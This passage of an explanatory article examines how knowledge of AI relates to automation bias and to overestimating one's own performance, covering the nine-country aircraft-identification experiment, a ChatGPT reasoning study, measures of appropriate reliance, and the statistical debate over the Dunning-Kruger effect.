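# How AI knowledge relates to automation bias and to overestimating one's own performance

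## The two claims and what they measure

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since studied it in medicine, hiring and military work. In related work, researchers study how well people judge their own performance when they work with an AI system. One might expect people who know more about AI to catch more of a system's mistakes and judge their own results more realistically.

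Two findings complicate that expectation. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft. People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers on an AI's advice more often than people with the least or the most background. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people solved law-school admission problems with ChatGPT. Those who gave higher ratings to their own technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. Both papers refer to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that low scorers on a task overestimate their performance more than high scorers do.

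### One wrong recommendation, three people

In the aircraft experiment, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aeroplane was friendly or enemy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later paper using the same task, lists the three features that distinguished the aircraft: wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After participants gave their first answer, a decision aid gave its own identification. The survey presented this aid sometimes as an AI algorithm and sometimes as a human analyst. Participants then kept or changed their first answer.

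Suppose the participant has correctly identified the aeroplane as friendly, but the AI algorithm identifies it as an enemy. Horowitz and Kahn's theory predicts that a novice, a moderate and an expert in AI will tend to respond differently.

The novice has barely heard of AI and distrusts it, so the novice keeps the answer "friendly". That is right, but the novice would have ignored the algorithm whatever it advised. The moderate has used chatbots and voice assistants and follows a little AI news. Horowitz and Kahn expected such people to know enough to think they understand AI but too little to recognise its limits. The moderate switches to "enemy", which is wrong. The expert knows that a well-tested classifier can still fail on a partly hidden image, weighs the advice against what the wing and tail looked like, and keeps "friendly".

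The novice and the expert behave identically in this round, but they differ when the advice is correct. In a second round, the aeroplane is an enemy, each person first answers "friendly" and the algorithm identifies it as "enemy". The novice again keeps the first answer and is wrong, while the moderate and the expert both switch and are right. Only the expert has identified both aircraft correctly. Over the two rounds, the novice has switched zero times, the moderate twice and the expert once, which follows the predicted curve.

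The curve claim that Horowitz and Kahn tested is narrower than this story. They built an index of AI background running from 0 to 1. As the index increased, the probability of changing one's answer after an algorithm's advice rose from about 20% to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16%. They counted any change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so calling this a peak in automation bias requires a further inference.

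The literacy claim instead relates people's ratings of their own AI literacy to how much they overestimate their performance. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many of 20 problems they had solved correctly using the AI, and subtracted the actual score. They then compared this overestimation with answers to SNAIL, a 31-item questionnaire on which non-experts rate their own AI literacy. Its correlation with the technical-understanding part of the questionnaire was 0.21, which is small. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release on the study, correctly refers to users who "considered themselves more AI literate". But in the same release Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence". The correlation cannot establish this, because it does not show causation and the questionnaire records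 only how literate people think they are.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and appropriate reliance

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that attributes both to people's habit of using the machine's cues instead of looking carefully themselves.

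Some experiments measure errors of omission and commission separately. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software. They also acted on false alerts. Because people miss some errors unaided, the group without software is needed to interpret the omission result. The aircraft experiment had no equivalent group. Its control participants gave one answer and moved on, so it could detect only errors of commission.

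Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though the evidence favours taking it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For rounds in which the algorithm contradicts a person's first answer, Kahn and colleagues sort the results into four cells:

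| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use (appropriate reliance) | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias (error of commission) | Correct rejection (appropriate reliance) |

The restriction to disagreements affects which cases count as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, sets out all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. The older way of scoring counts people as over-relying on the AI if they started out wrong, received equally wrong advice and stayed wrong, even though the advice may have changed nothing. Newer measures leave such cases out.

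The labels in the table describe outcomes and are only a rough guide to what people were thinking. Kahn and colleagues concede that a person may reject correct advice out of ordinary confidence in their first answer, without distrusting algorithms. The wrong-advice row has a similar weakness. If someone cannot tell good advice from bad, and the algorithm is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, their best policy is to follow it every time. The table would label the 20 resulting errors automation bias, even though any other policy would be expected to produce more errors overall.

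### Why a high switching rate does not prove bias

The switching rate is the share of decisions a person changes after seeing advice. It adds the two "follows" cells together, so it doesn't distinguish correct use from automation bias. In the invented example below, each person disagrees with an algorithm 100 times, and the algorithm is right in 50 of those cases.

| Invented person | Follows right advice (of 50) | Follows wrong advice (of 50) | Switching rate | Final answers right (of 100) |
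|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 5 | 50% | 90 |
| Ben | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| Carla | 10 | 10 | 20% | 50 |

Ana and Ben switch equally often, but Ben makes five times as many errors of commission. Carla switches far less than Ana but follows wrong advice twice as often. Carla ends with the same score as Ben, with less automation bias and more algorithm aversion, yet ranking the three by switching rate would make her appear the least biased. Raees and Papangelis point out that, in general, switching and agreement rates do not show whether reliance was appropriate.

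One remedy is to split the rate in two, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) does. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Ana scores 90% on both measures, Ben scores 50% on both, and Carla scores 20% on the first and 80% on the second.

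*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) goes further and separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. It defines the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from one's own judgment. Reliance counts as over-reliance only when that probability exceeds that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. Suppose the wing and tail were visible enough for a perfect judge to get every aircraft right. That judge would switch to the AI's answer 50 times and score 100. Ben also switches 50 times, so his 50 lost points all come from switching at the wrong times. Carla switches only 20 times, so she could score at most 70. She therefore loses 30 points by relying too little and another 20 by choosing badly. By this definition nobody in the table over-relies,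 even though Ben accepted wrong advice 25 times.

So a curve in switching could reflect more automation bias in the middle, more correct use there, or both. The switching rate alone is not enough to tell which.

### Judging a total and judging single answers

Fernandes and colleagues measured two parts of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Metacognitive accuracy is how closely a person's judgment of their overall performance matches their actual performance. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

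A person can have either accuracy or sensitivity without the other. Suppose Mira and Jonas each solve 13 of 20 problems. Mira correctly estimates 13, but she reports a confidence of 65 out of 100 on every answer, so her ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Jonas estimates 18, which is five too high, but his ratings separate the two perfectly because he reports 95 on each right answer and 85 on each wrong one. Fernandes and colleagues measured sensitivity by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Mira would score 0.5, which is chance level, and Jonas would score 1.

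The literacy claim is about people's estimates of their total score. Overestimation is signed, so an estimate three too high counts as +3 and one three too low counts as −3. *Knowing About Knowing* also reports the absolute error, which treats both estimates as equally miscalibrated.

Reliance on advice depends more on sensitivity, because someone deciding whether to give up a first answer needs to know how good that answer is. A correct estimate of the day's total is little help. Self-confidence can also reduce automation bias. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* describes underconfidence as a known driver of that bias, so an overconfident person would be less inclined to defer. The ChatGPT experiments complicate this, because participants estimated a score they had achieved with the AI. Those who estimated too high may have overrated themselves, ChatGPT, or both.

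### Four things called "AI knowledge"

SNAIL records people's own ratings of how well they understand AI, appraise it critically and apply it in practice, and nobody checks these ratings.

A *scored quiz* checks what people actually know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn used two questions. One asked which types of AI there are, and the correct choice was "supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning". Only 25 of the 9,016 members of the public who took the quiz got full marks on both questions.

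*Exposure* covers contact with AI, from hearing about it in the news to using translation software, owning a voice assistant or writing code. A person can have years of exposure and still not know how any of these systems work.

*Training received* means a course, a degree or a briefing. It is the only kind of AI knowledge that an experimenter can assign at random, so it is the most direct way to test whether knowledge changes behaviour. People can complete training without learning anything, so a good trial also needs a quiz.

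The AI background index mixes several of these. Horowitz and Kahn weighted the quiz at one fifth and familiarity and experience at two fifths each, because so few people could answer the quiz questions. Someone with full marks on the quiz and no recorded exposure would score 0.2, a little below the sample's average of 0.23, while someone with maximum exposure and a quiz score of zero would score 0.8. The horizontal axis of the curve therefore mostly measures exposure, whereas the literacy claim is based entirely on self-rating.

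Skill at the task is separate from knowledge of AI. A radar operator may recognise aircraft at a glance and know nothing about machine learning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience here meant experience reading mammograms, so the result does not show whether knowing how AI works would have protected anyone.

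Task skill also affects how often a person should switch. In the aircraft experiment, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right, regardless of the participant's first answer. If a participant's first answers are right 80 times in 100, the algorithm will on average wrongly contradict 40 of those and rightly contradict 10 of the 20 mistakes, so four in five disagreements involve bad advice. For a participant who guesses, the split is even. The skilled participant should therefore switch less often, regardless of how much either of them knows about AI.

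Horowitz and Kahn accounted for this by including participants' accuracy on five practice rounds in their statistical models. Five rounds measure skill only roughly, since nearly one in five people guessing at random would get at least four right.

### The apparent conflict at the top

The two claims seem to conflict about the people who know most about AI. According to Horowitz and Kahn, people with the most AI background have learned when to question an algorithm and come closest to relying on it appropriately. In Fernandes and colleagues' data, people who rate their technical understanding highest tend to overestimate their own performance the most. It would be odd for the same person to weigh each piece of AI advice well and then badly misjudge the results of working with AI.

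Someone with moderate knowledge who feels like an expert would score near the middle of a scale based on quizzes and exposure, but near the top of one based on self-rating. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation of their curve depends on such people, who think they understand AI better than they do. Neither experiment measured the gap between what people knew about AI and what they thought they knew, because Horowitz and Kahn gave a quiz without asking people how well they thought they had done, and Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate their AI literacy without testing it.

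The apparent conflict could also come from the analysis. A correlation summarises a relationship with a single straight line, so overestimation might rise through most of the range and fall among a few real experts without the correlation showing it. Or the conflict may be real, if judging individual pieces of advice and judging one's own overall performance are separate abilities that AI knowledge affects differently. It is also possible that one of the two patterns does not hold up.

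## The Dunning-Kruger effect and the charge that it is an artifact

Psychologists use the name "Dunning-Kruger effect" both for a pattern, in which low scorers overestimate their performance more than high scorers do, and for one explanation of it, that low scorers lack the skill to notice their mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn cite the effect to explain why people with a moderate AI background might trust an algorithm too readily. Fernandes and colleagues argue that working with ChatGPT makes the effect disappear.

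Most researchers on both sides accept that the pattern is common. Critics who call it an artifact argue that it would appear even if low and high scorers were equally accurate in judging themselves.

### Kruger and Dunning's experiments

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell University undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar and asked them how well they had done. In the humour experiment, 65 students rated 30 jokes, and the researchers scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The students then rated their own ability to recognise what is funny on a percentile scale, where 50 meant average. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile, better than about 12% of the group, but placed themselves at the 58th.

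Three further experiments used questions with definite answers. The table shows where students actually ranked on each test and where they thought they ranked.

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter, actual percentile | Bottom quarter, own estimate | Top quarter, actual percentile | Top quarter, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic questions | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| English grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
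| Card puzzles in logic | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

Measuring performance in percentiles makes the lowest scorers' overestimates look large. According to an essay in Scientific American, people in the bottom quarter by definition outscore an average of only 12.5% of the group. If they place themselves at the 50th percentile, they overestimate their standing by an average of 37.5 points.

In the law-school experiment, students also estimated how many of the 20 questions they had answered correctly. Weak and strong students gave similar estimates. The bottom quarter estimated 14.2 on average but got 9.6 right, while the top quarter estimated 14.0 and got 16.9 right. Across the whole class, the average estimate of 13.3 was close to the average score of 12.9.

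Kruger and Dunning explained the pattern by a "dual burden", in which the lack of skill that leads low scorers to make mistakes also keeps them from recognising those mistakes. Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule, for example, will break it and see nothing wrong on rereading the sentence.

To test this, the researchers invited the bottom and top quarters of the grammar group back some weeks later and had each student mark five classmates' tests. The top quarter's marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter. After seeing their classmates' work, top students raised their estimates of their own rank, but bottom students did not lower theirs. The researchers concluded that top students had wrongly assumed other people were as good as they were, while bottom students had misjudged themselves.

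Kruger and Dunning also limit their claim. People overestimate themselves only if they know enough to produce an answer that seems right to them. Most people know that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. The explanation also applies mainly to skills that consist of knowledge. A poor golfer can know a lot about golf and can see where the ball lands, so he can recognize a bad shot.

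### The training study

The card puzzles were part of an experiment on whether teaching people a skill improves their self-assessment. Each puzzle showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, with a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". Students had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule (here, A and 4). They attempted ten puzzles and estimated their scores. A random half then spent about ten minutes on a packet that taught them how to solve such puzzles, while the rest did an unrelated task. Finally, everyone went back over their own answers, marked each one as right or wrong, and estimated their total again.

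Students in the bottom quarter had averaged 0.3 correct answers out of 10. Those who received the training lowered their average estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The trained students could also tell whether an answer was right for 9.3 of their ten answers on average, compared with 3.5 for the untrained.

Because students received the packet at random, this is good evidence that learning the rules of a task helps people recognise their earlier errors. It is weaker evidence about why untrained low scorers overestimate themselves. In Kruger and Dunning's statistical analysis, poor insight accounted for the inflated estimates. But a student who gets every answer wrong and marks six as right has misjudged six answers and also overestimated their score by six. In the bottom quarter, the measures of insight and overestimation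 were therefore almost the same number.

The training also reduced overconfidence among the weakest students. That is the opposite of what one would expect if a little learning were dangerous.

### The beginner's bubble

*Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), a later project by Carmen Sanchez and Dunning, provides evidence that slight knowledge can increase overconfidence. In four of its six studies, participants did tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that were only partly reliable. Annie Duke, who writes about decision-making, reports in her summary, *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, that participants were right 55% of the time at the start and estimated their accuracy at 50%.

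Confidence then rose much faster than accuracy. A handful of correct diagnoses was enough to cause this, according to an essay co-written by Dunning and excerpted in Hot Air's *Skeptics say, "Do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022). Sanchez and Dunning traced this "beginner's bubble" to mistaken theories that participants built on their first few cases. Participants corrected these theories as they saw more cases, and their confidence levelled off while their accuracy kept improving. Their confidence then began to rise again.

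The other two studies looked at financial literacy across adulthood. Self-ratings rose sharply among young adults, levelled off among older ones and rose again in late adulthood, while actual knowledge increased slowly throughout. This fits the bubble, but people of different ages differ in many ways besides their experience with money, so the diagnosis tasks are better evidence that learning itself causes the surge.

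Popular accounts often illustrate the Dunning-Kruger effect with a curve in which a beginner's confidence rises to a peak called "Mount Stupid", drops into a valley and slowly recovers as expertise grows. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, call the peak an artistic invention and note that the curve does not come from real data. The curve does not appear in the 1999 paper. On all three tests in that paper's table, the top quarter ranked their own performance higher than the bottom quarter ranked theirs. The beginner's bubble resembles the curve's initial rise, but Sanchez and Dunning found that confidence then levelled off, with no deep valley.

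In the 1999 studies, the least skilled people overestimated themselves most. In the diagnosis studies, complete beginners were not overconfident but became so after a little practice. An explanation of the aircraft experiment in which moderate knowledge of AI leads to misplaced trust needs evidence like that from the diagnosis studies.

Some other studies have similar findings. Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* describes how Joana Gonçalves de Sá and colleagues analyzed four large surveys of scientific knowledge, covering 30 years in Europe and the United States. Overconfidence was highest among people with a fair amount of knowledge, which contradicts the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern. The Learning Scientists' *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment in which participants were least accurate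 and most overconfident after a brief review of medical information.

Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, tested overconfidence by having 410 people in Paris and Montreal solve anagrams for money. Players who cleared an easy first level could take €10 and stop, or try a harder one. Clearing the harder level earned them €14 and a chance to go on to a bigger prize, but failing it left them with €4. Among the slowest third of players, 102 cleared the easy level. About 55 of them gave up the €10 to try the harder level, and only five cleared it.

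On average, players became overconfident faster than they learned their true ability. However, the anagrams became harder as players gained experience. People tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones, so the increasing difficulty may have caused some of the growth in overconfidence.

### Drawing the chart without any difference in insight

Suppose that everyone who takes a test estimates their percentile by the same rule:

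estimate = 66 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50)

Under this rule, people on average place themselves at the 66th percentile, as students did in the humour experiment. Their estimates rise by only one point for every five points of true rank. Everyone uses the same rule, so no group has better insight than any other.

| Quarter | Average actual percentile | Estimate under the rule | Error | Estimate if the rule centres on 50 | Error |
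|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 58.5 | +46 | 42.5 | +30 |
| Second | 37.5 | 63.5 | +26 | 47.5 | +10 |
| Third | 62.5 | 68.5 | +6 | 52.5 | −10 |
| Top | 87.5 | 73.5 | −14 | 57.5 | −30 |

The third and fourth columns reproduce the familiar chart. The bottom quarter's estimate of 58.5 is almost exactly the 58 that Kruger and Dunning found for humour. The rule gives only averages. Real people's estimates would scatter around them, but this would not change the average for each quarter.

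*Regression to the mean* produces the tilt. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. In McIntosh and Della Sala's example, the 25 shortest people in a group of 100 will not all be the 25 lightest, so as a group they will rank higher for weight than for height. The imperfect correlation is enough to explain this, without a theory of why short people are overweight.

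In self-assessment, regression can come from luck on the test. A student might normally answer 12 of 20 grammar questions correctly and always estimate 12. If she scores 9 on an unlucky day, she appears to overestimate by three, and if she scores 15 on a lucky day, she appears to underestimate by three. Regression can also come from the estimates, because people have only a vague idea of how they did, and even a perfect measure of skill would not remove this source.

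People generally rate themselves above average on familiar tasks. This *better-than-average effect* raises everyone's estimate, which is why the rule starts from 66. Kruger and Dunning argued that regression alone should produce errors of similar size at both ends, but their bottom quarter's error was nearly four times as large as their top quarter's. They were right about regression alone, which gives +30 and −30 in the last two columns of the table. But adding 16 points to everyone's estimate changes these errors to +46 and −14, so the unequal errors do not show that low scorers have less insight.

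*Floor and ceiling limits* restrict which mistakes people can make. Suppose someone scores 2 out of 20 and is equally likely to guess four too low, exactly right or four too high. The lowest guess would be −2, but the scale stops at 0, so it becomes 0. The three possible guesses are then 0, 2 and 6, which average 2.67, so the person slightly overestimates on average without any bias. Near a perfect score, the upper limit leads to underestimation in the same way.

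Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argue that the limits of the grading scale are enough to produce the whole pattern. In their data, 665 economics students in Moscow predicted their statistics grade halfway through the exam and earned a bonus point if they came within three points. The researchers modelled each prediction as the true grade plus a random error with the same spread for everyone, and kept predictions between 0 and 100. The model produced the Dunning-Kruger pattern and could fit the average predictions almost perfectly.

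That close fit is less decisive than it sounds, because the model matched the average curve almost perfectly only with an error spread of 29.6 points. Fitting the model to individual predictions gave a spread of about 12.7 points, and the resulting curve matched weak students better than strong ones. The limits of the scale also cannot explain much of the law-school result, because the bottom quarter averaged 9.6 out of 20 and had plenty of room to guess too low. They matter far more for the card puzzles, where the bottom quarter had almost nothing right and every student in the top quarter had a perfect score.

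A *built-in correlation* arises when researchers compare a score with a difference that contains the same score. Overestimation is the estimate minus the score, so a higher score automatically lowers it. If you roll two dice many times and treat the first die as the score and the second as the estimate, the "overestimation" will have a correlation of about −0.71 with the score, although the dice are unrelated. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (Economics from the Top Down, 2022) makes this its main objection to the effect.

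The general formula shows what this objection does and does not establish:

covariance(score, estimate − score) = (slope − 1) × variance(score)

The slope is how much the average estimate rises for each extra point of score. If people knew their scores exactly, the slope would be 1 and there would be no correlation between score and overestimation. The negative correlation therefore shows that people's estimates rise too slowly with their scores, but it cannot show whether low scorers judge their own performance less accurately than high scorers do.

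### Can a better test of skill rescue the effect?

In 2002, the psychologists Joachim Krueger (not Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller argued that regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect could together explain the 1999 results without any special deficit among low scorers. Around the same time, Ackerman and colleagues showed that two simulated variables with a correlation of only 0.19 could produce a similar chart, as Magnus and Peresetsky recount.

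Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal. They reanalysed their data to allow for unreliable test scores and found that regression did not adequately explain the pattern. Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008) extended this reply with a meta-analysis and studies in more realistic settings. They also corrected for measurement error, and concluded that the dual-burden explanation fitted the data better than regression or task difficulty did.

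Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, also cites a study by Feld and colleagues in which economics students estimated their exam results and the researchers ranked their skill by their grades in earlier courses. Because the exam score was used only to check the estimates and not to rank skill, bad luck on the exam could not put a student in the bottom group. The Dunning-Kruger pattern was somewhat weaker but still present.

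These replies deal with luck on the test, but critics had made a broader point. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, distinguishes two arguments in Krueger and Mueller's paper, one about unreliable scores and a more serious one about difference scores, and says the 2002 reply answered only the first. That matters because the shared rule above still produces the chart when its input is each person's true percentile, with no luck involved. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, accept that double use of the score cannot be the whole explanation, but maintain that any imperfect link between ability and self-estimates will produce the pattern.

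Burson and colleagues (2006) tested the statistical account by changing how difficult the task seemed. People tend to rate themselves below average on tasks that seem hard. When the researchers made a quiz harder by demanding very precise answers, the worst performers judged themselves fairly accurately and the best greatly underestimated themselves. The shared rule predicts this. If the average self-estimate falls from 66 to 35, the bottom quarter estimates 27.5, which is 15 points too high, and the top quarter estimates 42.5, which is 45 points too low. The dual-burden explanation does not obviously explain why the most skilled people would seem to have the least insight.

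In 2016, Nuhfer and colleagues used random simulated data to show how easily the usual charts can mislead. In 2017, they reported on more than a thousand people in science faculties, from new undergraduates to professors, who rated their competence in many separate areas and took an equally varied test. Most people were fairly accurate, and underestimates were as common as overestimates. Professors' errors fell within a narrower range than undergraduates', but the less skilled were not systematically overconfident. Dunning objects that the researchers sorted people into crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident, and so discarded much of the detail they had collected.

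### Looking for unequal insight

If the usual chart cannot settle the question, researchers need a result that would differ depending on whether low and high performers have equal insight into their own performance. *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) presents a model that can be used to work out what that result would be. In the model, a person forms a belief about whether each answer is right, and that belief has some probability of being wrong.

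In a simplified version, people judge whether each of their 20 answers is right and add up those they think are. If everyone has equal insight, they all misjudge 25% of their answers. If insight is unequal, the misjudgement rate falls steadily from 40% for someone with nothing right to 10% for someone with everything right. Jansen and colleagues use these two end points in one of their illustrations.

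| Actual score out of 20 | Average estimate, equal insight | Average estimate, unequal insight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 13.25 |
| 20 | 15 | 18 |

Both columns show overestimation at the bottom and underestimation at the top. Estimates follow a straight line when insight is equal, but when it is unequal they barely change between scores of 0 and 5, then rise steeply among high scorers. Unequal insight also makes low scorers' estimates more scattered. In this example, the standard deviation is about 2.2 answers for people who got nothing right and 1.3 for people who got everything right. With equal insight, it is about 1.9 for everyone.

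Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for both signs in a general community sample, using measured and self-assessed intelligence. They tested for greater scatter among low scorers with the Glejser test, which checks whether the size of the errors around a fitted line changes along it. They tested for a bend by adding a squared term to the regression. Magnus and Peresetsky report that these tests gave much less support to the effect than the original analysis had.

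Hiller (2023) criticised the conversion of self-ratings into IQ scores. Someone who chose 20 on a 25-point scale was treated as claiming an IQ of 135, at the 99th percentile, but may have meant something closer to the 80th percentile, or an IQ of about 112. This conversion could easily distort a test for a bend. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, a reply to Hiller, repeated the analysis with the conversion Hiller recommended and again found no evidence for the effect. Whichever conversion is used, the data are also limited because participants rated their general intelligence rather than how they had just done on a particular test, while the dual-burden explanation concerns specific skills.

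Jansen and colleagues repeated the grammar and logic experiments with about 4,000 participants in each, enough to examine the shape of the relationship in detail. They compared two versions of their model. In both, people rationally combine evidence from the test with their prior beliefs about their ability. Suppose two people each expect to get 14 out of 20 answers right and give that expectation the same weight as their impression of the test. If one correctly believes they got 8 right and the other correctly believes they got 18, they will estimate 11 and 16. The low scorer overestimates by three and the high scorer underestimates by two, although both reasoned in the same sensible way.

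Regression can have a psychological cause, because people with limited evidence about themselves have good reason to rely on their prior expectations. If they expected to do well, low scorers will overestimate more than high scorers underestimate, even if both groups have equal insight into their performance. Simulations by the website ClearerThinking, quoted in *You're probably overestimating how well you understand*, also reproduce most real results from two simple assumptions. One is that people place themselves closer to the average than they are, which may or may not be rational.

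Only one version of the model made low scorers worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and it fitted the data better for both grammar and logic. Dunning takes this as support for the dual-burden explanation. McIntosh and Della Sala reply that the improvement was slight and accounted for only a small part of the pattern, at the extremes of ability. When Jansen and colleagues plotted the results by quarters, the two versions looked the same. The study also inferred people's insight from their estimates of their total scores and did not measure it directly.

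These readings are compatible. Low scorers in the two tasks were probably somewhat worse at recognising their errors, and the large samples made that difference detectable. But the familiar chart would have looked much the same without it, so the chart is poor evidence for the dual burden.

### Measuring insight directly

In a more direct test in 2019, McIntosh and colleagues asked people to point at dots that flashed on a touchscreen and rate their performance after each attempt. Less accurate people overestimated their overall success more, as usual, and also showed less insight in their ratings of each attempt. The researchers then gave less accurate people larger dots and more accurate people smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half. The difference in overestimation disappeared but the difference in insight remained, so poor insight could not have caused the original pattern.

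Pointing at dots is largely a physical skill, though, and Kruger and Dunning had expected their explanation to apply mainly where competence depends on knowledge. McIntosh and colleagues followed up with a reasoning task, matrix puzzles, in *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022). The study was a Registered Report, so a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They concluded that less skilled people had less information about how they were doing but processed it as well as skilled people did. In the subtitle, they call this an "empirical refutation" of the dual-burden account. The study is stronger evidence against that account than the dot experiment because it tests an intellectual skill, although it uses only one such task.

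Dunning and Yuhan Han have since compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, recording people's confidence in each answer. According to the Templeton Foundation, experts were less overconfident on average, though the advantage varied. This fits the idea that knowledge helps people see what they do not know. It does not by itself show that low scorers overestimate their totals because they lack insight, since the questions are also harder for non-experts.

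Dunning also cites cases that do not rely on the usual chart. Of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 failed the test. Only three of those 36 recognised their failure before seeing a video of their performance, and 17 did afterwards. Unrecognised failures are a serious problem for anyone who relies on self-assessment, but they would also occur in a class where everybody assumed they had passed, so they do not show that failing students had less insight than the others.

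His financial example suggests a more specific mechanism. £100 invested at 5% interest compounded annually grows to about £265 in 20 years. People who forget about compounding calculate £200 and are confident in the answer because they have applied a clear rule correctly, while people with no rule in mind are more aware that they are guessing. In work with Williams and Kruger, Dunning found the strongest overconfidence among people with such systematic misconceptions. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that a wrong rule can cause genuine overconfidence. Such rules also resemble the mistaken theories in the beginner's bubble, and they could explain why a little knowledge is sometimes worse than none.

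The two sides still mean different things by "the Dunning-Kruger effect". Dunning argues that the effect is real whatever causes it, since low scorers do overestimate themselves and may act on the mistake. McIntosh and Della Sala agree that the pattern is strong but deny that it supports the dual-burden explanation. Conversable Economist's *Interview with David Dunning of Dunning-Kruger Fame* (2024) still presents the effect as a lack of the expertise needed to recognise one's own lack of expertise. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes both the interpretation and the measurement of the effect as debated.

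### What a study must show to go beyond the artifact

To show a difference in self-insight, a study needs a measure of skill or knowledge separate from the score it uses to judge people's estimates. Otherwise, bad luck on a single test will make some people look both unskilled and overconfident. Researchers should also report estimates and scores separately. Suppose two groups both estimate 17 correct answers out of 20, but one gets 14 and the other 12. The second group overestimates by two more answers only because it scored lower.

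Measuring skill separately does not rule out the artifact, because imprecise self-estimates still regress towards their average. The researchers would also need to compare their results with the pattern expected if people at every skill level had equal insight into their own performance, given the average level of optimism and the limits of the scale. Quartile averages are too coarse for this comparison. A bend in the relationship between skill and self-estimates across the full range, or greater scatter at one end, would be more informative, provided that the sample includes enough people at the extremes and the scale itself does not cause the bend.

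Confidence ratings for individual answers give a more direct test of insight. Difficulty affects this test too, because someone who gets nearly everything wrong has few correct answers to recognise. Researchers should therefore compare people at similar success rates, as McIntosh and colleagues did with the dots. If low scorers still have less insight, the study must also show that the difference in insight accounts for their greater overestimation.

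Testing whether slight knowledge makes people overconfident requires a different comparison, between people with no knowledge, a little knowledge and much more, all answering the same questions. The most convincing design would randomly assign people to no lesson, a short lesson or a long one, then measure their confidence and accuracy. For the claim to hold, overconfidence would have to rise after the short lesson and be lower after the long one. If it only fell as people learned more, as it did among the weakest students in the 1999 training study, that would count against the claim.

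## The nine-country aircraft-identification experiment

The claim that reliance on AI peaks at a middling level of knowledge comes from a survey experiment by Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations. Earlier experiments on automation bias had mostly used small American samples and rarely involved military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn's June 2023 preprint contains the detailed figures. *International Studies Quarterly* published their article in March 2024, and its abstract summarises the results in almost the same words as the preprint.

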